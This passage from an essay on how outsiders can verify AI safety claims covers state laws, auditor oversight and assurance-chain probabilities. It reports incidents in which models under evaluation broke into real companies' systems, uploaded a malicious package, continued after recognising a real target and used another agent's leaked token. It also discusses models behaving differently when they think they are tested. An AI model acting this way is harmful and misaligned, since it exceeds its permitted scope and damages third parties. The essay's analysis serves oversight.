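New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, relies on developers' own disclosures and incident reports and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. A New York buyer of M would get more documents from the developer, backed by legal penalties, but no independent report.

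The White House Accord asks for more, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. A company could ignore its auditor without penalty under the accord, though laws against deceiving customers and investors still apply, and breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing. These pressures may be enough to get auditors hired, but they don't give auditors a right to see anything.

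### An auditor of auditors

Illinois will require audits without saying who decides whether an auditor is good enough. The act calls for "demonstrated competence" and for audits that follow generally accepted standards, but AI safety auditing has few such standards. In practice, the developer will make the first judgment when it hires the auditor. California will designate verifiers and register auditors, but neither of its new laws requires developers to have an audit. A developer in Illinois could choose to hire an organisation that California has designated, which would provide some outside check on the auditor.

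Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic solution, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which was created after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Being outside the government would ideally let it keep pace with the industry. They also propose accrediting auditors in several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties, so that an expert in biological risks wouldn't automatically qualify to audit computer security.

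PCAOB inspectors select some of an audit firm's past audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. They don't redo the companies' accounts. They visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The board can fine auditors or bar them from the profession. The US securities regulator appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

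An equivalent body for AI might inspect the evaluator's file on M and find that the evaluator had read only the developer's summary table. But the inspection wouldn't reveal that the developer had supplied false transcripts, because the evaluator could have examined them carefully and documented the work well.

The PCAOB's record suggests that such inspections find many problems. It found at least one failure to gather enough evidence in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these aren't rates for audits in general, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Still, the rates are high for a profession that has had two decades of outside inspection.

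Auditors can also game the inspections. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff used stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. They got the lists through current and former PCAOB employees. PIP had done something similar when inspectors announced their visits. An AI oversight body would need to keep secret which audits it planned to inspect, and copy the files before anyone could change them.

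The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommends in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* that policymakers define the skills AI auditors need. Overseeing bodies would then test those skills regularly, keep public registers, handle complaints, organise peer reviews and publish the results of disciplinary cases. Auditors would also have to carry insurance against claims for bad work, once suitable policies exist.

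California's register covers part of this list. It will be public, with a complaints process and protection for auditors' employees who report violations. It does not include peer review or regular competence tests, although the agency can add its own professional standards.

The Partnership's most important suggestion may be that professional associations consider standard terms that let an overseer see information about an auditor's clients. Without such terms, a developer's confidentiality agreement could prevent the overseer from seeing the files it needs. METR and Redwood did their summer review on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, so an overseer would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to read their working notes.

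The new state laws differ on whether auditors must keep their evidence. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. The Illinois act lets a developer protect trade secrets and security by forbidding its auditor to take notes, copy documents or keep any of the material. The developer must keep the finished report, but an inspector who wanted to know in 2030 how the auditor had checked M's figure in 2028 might have only that report and the auditor's memory to rely on.

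## Which link is the weakest, and how can one tell?

Suppose M's buyer can ask for one improvement before signing a contract, such as a public log of test runs or a regular check on the filter. To choose well, the buyer needs a rough idea of how likely each link is to fail without anybody noticing. If that probability is p_i for link i, and the links fail independently of each other, then

P(chain holds) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

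The probabilities in the table below are invented. The last row is new and covers the possibilities that M recognises tests and that it gives in during long conversations.

| Link | Chance that it fails unnoticed | Chance that the chain holds if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The training record is accurate | 5% | 48% |
| The tests ran on M-3 | 2% | 46% |
| The test run and scoring are correct | 4% | 47% |
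| The report omits no worse result | 10% | 50% |
| The host serves the weights of M-3 | 3% | 47% |
| The host uses the tested prompt, filter and precision | 15% | 53% |
| All this still holds on 1 October | 10% | 50% |
| An accredited body examined M | 5% | 48% |
| M behaves in use as it did in the tests | 20% | 57% |

Multiplying the links' reliabilities gives about 45%, so the chain is slightly more likely to fail than to hold, even though every link is at least 80% reliable.

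The last column shows where certainty would help most. It also gives each link's Birnbaum importance, a measure named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in the 1960s:

importance of link i = P(chain holds if link i holds) − P(chain holds if link i fails)

In a simple chain the second term is zero, because one failed link breaks the chain. The importance is also the number of percentage points the result rises for each point the buyer takes off p_i. M's behaviour outside the tests has the highest importance, 0.57, so taking one point off its p_i adds 0.57 points to the result.

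But some links are much harder to improve than others. If a year of research would cut the last figure only from 20% to 18%, the chain would gain about one percentage point. If a monthly check on the filter would cut that link's figure from 15% to 5%, the chain would gain about five. The buyer should ask for the filter check, even though the last link is weaker.

### When two checks fail together

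The 4% for scoring comes from two checks of the results, one by the developer and one by the evaluator. We assume that there is always a mistake to find and that each of them misses it 20% of the time. If they miss it independently, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

However, both use the same grading model. If a flaw in that model defeats both checks 10% of the time, the figure becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 13.6%

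and the whole chain drops from 45% to 41%. The 20% here covers only each party's own oversights. If it already included the flaw in the grading model, both would miss the mistake about 11.1% of the time, which is still almost three times the original estimate.

Adding a third evaluator with the same grading model would reduce the chance that everyone misses the mistake only from 13.6% to 10.7%, and no number of such evaluators could bring it below 10%. It would be better for M's evaluator to use a different company's grading model. Even if that model had its own flaws 10% of the time, each party would miss the mistake 28% of the time, and both would miss it 7.8% of the time.

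Shared causes have the opposite effect on separate links, because breaking two links at once does no more harm to the claim than breaking one. If two links each fail 10% of the time, both hold 81% of the time when their failures are independent, but 90% of the time when they always fail together. With M's figures, including the 13.6%, the chain could hold anywhere from 16% to 80% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. The 41% is therefore not a precise estimate, even if every number in the table is right.

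### One contractor, four developers

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discovered that they shared a weakness. All four used a startup called Irregular to test how well their models could break into computer systems. The tests took place in simulated networks, but some of the machines were connected to the real internet by mistake, and models broke into real companies' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company, broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet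 connection, although the earliest intrusions dated from April.

Anthropic found the intrusions in late July, when OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to search its old transcripts. Only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed involved an intrusion, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of such incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and adds that they usually came after hundreds of turns. Models in these tests are supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything they do.

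Anthropic says it told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says that on 29 July Irregular told it about OpenAI's own case. Meta disclosed an intrusion in early August, and *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta also learned of it from Irregular. Google confirmed in September that its model Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. These dates suggest that the other developers found out because Anthropic had looked for such cases.

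Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out how much the common supplier changes the meaning of these events. One badly configured test environment is mainly evidence about how the companies manage a supplier, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do. Likewise, if four developers publish reassuring scores from one contractor's tests, a mistake in those tests could make all four scores wrong in the same direction, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

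Sources disagree about how much the four cases had in common. Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, since it describes three incidents in three different scenarios. But the failed separation from the internet was common to all the cases, so the four developers' tests cannot be treated as independent.

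A buyer may also be unable to find out which companies share a supplier. Before Google's case became public, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether the problem had affected any other clients.

Public bodies can be shared dependencies too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies. In July it ran a hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on, and later identified 19 events in which models had exceeded the agreed limits. According to OpenAI, two involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another developer's models. In one case, what one company's model did in its test affected what another's could do, because Sol used an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing website, that the other developer's agent had left in public view.

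METR covers even more of the leading developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, so a mistake in METR's methods or a break-in at METR could affect what the public believes about all four. METR treats a break-in as a real possibility. It reported two security incidents of its own in August, including the theft of a key for using public models.

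There are good reasons to share an evaluator. Readers can compare four companies more easily when one team has examined them all, and few teams have the necessary skills. An evaluator that works with four developers also has less to lose by offending one of them. Using METR so widely probably reduces the pressure to please developers, but it increases the risk that the same mistake affects all four evaluations. A second evaluator could limit that risk by repeating part of METR's work with its own software and test questions.

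### One company in several roles

Parties that look separate on a list may also have the same owner. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run large AI models, and some of those chips sign attestations using keys that Nvidia vouches for. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, where people share more than 3 million models.

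Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by late October. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to that story and Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

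Hugging Face may also become an evaluator, a role it was discussing with Anthropic in October, according to Reuters. Nvidia also backs both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the purchase goes through and the talks succeed, one company could make the chips, vouch for their keys, host model weights and evaluate a developer it has a financial interest in.

A merger like this would shorten a failure set for M. The earlier list included {host, chip maker} for a faked attestation of the weights. If each has a 2% chance of cheating and they decide independently, the chance that both cheat is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. If Nvidia were both host and chip maker, the set would become {Nvidia} and the chance could be as high as 2%, which is fifty times higher. A host willing to tamper with its own servers could already defeat the chip's protection on its own, but a host that controlled the signing keys wouldn't need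 to open a server.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every developer and to other companies' chips. That addresses a worry about competition, but it doesn't separate the people who would evaluate models from those who sell chips. In *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists model evaluation among the things Nvidia can help Hugging Face improve. Nvidia may well do so, since better tools and more computing power would help any evaluator. An evaluation unit with its own budget and the right to publish without the parent company's approval would resolve most of the concern about independence.

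Common ownership is less of a problem where buyers can check for themselves. Someone who downloads M's weights from Hugging Face can compare their digest with one on the developer's website, whoever owns Hugging Face. For the other links, a buyer should add a column to the list naming each party's owner and large investors, and update it when companies change hands.

### A deceiver chooses the link

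The figures so far suit mistakes, which happen without regard to who is watching. A dishonest developer would look for the link where it is least likely to get caught. Suppose that M's developer knows its chances of being caught at each of the four links it can break alone:

| What the developer could do | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|
| Hide something in the training record | 20% |
| Test a snapshot other than M-3 | 60% |
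| Leave out a worse result | 10% |
| Change the model after the tests | 30% |

The average is 30%, so a developer that picked a link at random would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 90% for a developer that leaves out a worse result.

If secure hardware made it impossible to test the wrong snapshot, the average chance of detection would rise to 40%, but the developer would still leave out the worse result and succeed 90% of the time. A public log of runs would help more. But even if it raised the chance of catching an omission from 10% to 80%, the developer's success rate would fall only to 80%, because the developer would switch to the training record, the next weakest link. To bring that rate below half, the buyer would have to raise the chance of detection above 50% at all four links.

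Secrecy can partly make up for a lack of resources. Suppose an evaluator has time to examine only one of the four links thoroughly. If it announces its choice, the developer will cheat somewhere else. If it picks the link at random and keeps the choice secret, every form of cheating has at least a 25% chance of being discovered. This only works if the developer can't tell from the evaluator's requests which link it chose, so the evaluator might, for instance, ask for the records of all four.

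The 90% is the probability that a developer determined to deceive the buyer would get away with it. This differs from the probability that M's claim is false, because some developers would not cheat even if they were sure to succeed, and others would be deterred by a 10% chance of public disgrace.

### Four candidates for the weakest link

People who study safety claims disagree about which link is weakest. Some point to the missing connection between the model that was tested and the one users are served. Others worry more about the developer's control of the evidence, auditors' incentives, or whether the tests measure the right thing.

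The missing connection between a served model and its tests is the most clearly documented weakness. Abraham and Bucknall found that no outsider could match the two. None of the seven developers that offer both an API and a chatbot said which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. Only two of the nine developers in the full sample marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

This shows that a mismatch could go unnoticed, but not how often one occurs. The connection is the weakest point only if hosts change prompts, filters or weights fairly often and some of those changes raise the rate of harmful answers. The first condition is plausible, but there is little public evidence on the second because most outside tests of served models use harmless requests.

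The developer's control of evidence would be a more serious weakness if developers often left out unfavourable results. Private testing on Chatbot Arena showed that companies will report the best of many scores when the rules allow it. Google's case is milder. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google hadn't thought the May intrusions warranted public disclosure, because they did no harm to the companies. Google may have judged the harm correctly, but outsiders couldn't question that judgement without knowing about the intrusions. Anthropic, by contrast, searched for its own incidents and published them within a week.

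Auditors' incentives matter only when there is something for the auditor to find. In M's scoring link, the evaluator's diligence matters for the 20% of mistakes that the developer's own check misses. Cutting the evaluator's miss rate from 20% to 10% would raise the chance that M's whole chain holds by less than one percentage point. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, most plants broke the limit for airborne particles, so a lenient auditor had plenty to conceal. Auditors' incentives would be the worst problem for AI if developers' figures were often wrong and auditors could see this but preferred not to report it.

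Doubts about the tests themselves are different because they can arise even when everyone is careful and honest. In the incidents at Irregular, for example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public website during a test. Anthropic reports that the model had written beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

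These were accidents with three different models, so they can't show how much a belief about being tested usually changes behaviour. They do show that the effect can go in either direction. A model may behave worse because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt, or better because it thinks somebody is grading it. The tests also ran without the public service's filters, which Anthropic says would have blocked what the models did. The validity of tests would be the weakest link only if differences like these were common and large enough to push a rate over the announced limit.

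### When the ranking changes

In M's table, the order of the four candidates depends on what one assumes. Under "honest mistakes", the figures are the same as in the first table, with scoring at 13.6% because of the shared grading model.

In the "pressure" case, whose numbers are also invented, the developer badly needs a good result and the outside checkers want to be hired again. The chance that the report omits a worse result rises to 40%, and the chances that the training record is false and that the tests ran on another snapshot each rise to 10%. The evaluator overlooks half the mistakes instead of a fifth, which raises the figure for scoring to 19%. The figure for the certifier rises to 15%, and the other figures stay the same.

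| Candidate | Links it covers | Fails under honest mistakes | Fails under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection between tested and served model | Weights, prompt and filter, date | 26% | 26% |
| Validity of the tests | Behaviour in use | 20% | 20% |
| Evaluators and certifiers | Scoring, certificate | 18% | 31% |
| Developer's control of evidence | Training record, tested snapshot, omitted results | 16% | 51% |

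The developer's control of evidence moves from last to first in the ranking of weak links when the cause of failure changes from honest mistakes to pressure. Under honest mistakes, the whole chain holds 41% of the time, and a perfect connection between the tested and served model would raise this to 55%. Under pressure, the chain holds only 20% of the time. Perfecting the same connection would raise this to 27%, while making the developer's evidence completely reliable would raise it to 41%.

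The order also depends on how the buyer divides up the chain. If the only failures are honest mistakes, the connection comes first because it covers three links, though each of the three is stronger than M's behaviour in use. A buyer who could perfect only one link should therefore start with M's behaviour in use, but one who could pay for a single tool covering weights, prompt, filter and date should prefer the tool.

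In the case of honest mistakes, changing one figure far enough would make a different link the weakest. The validity of the tests would be the weakest link if the chance that M behaves differently in use rose from 20% to more than 26%. The evaluators and certifiers would be the weakest only if the evaluator overlooked about two thirds of the mistakes instead of a fifth. The developer's control of evidence would be the weakest if the chance of an omitted result rose from 10% to just over 20%.

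The figures for validity and omission are therefore the most useful to estimate precisely, since fairly small changes in either would alter the buyer's priorities. An evaluator can refine the validity figure by comparing M's answers in tests with a sample of its answers to real users, if the developer and the host allow it. Refining the omission figure would require comparing the number of test runs developers report with a complete count of those they start, which no leading developer is known to publish.
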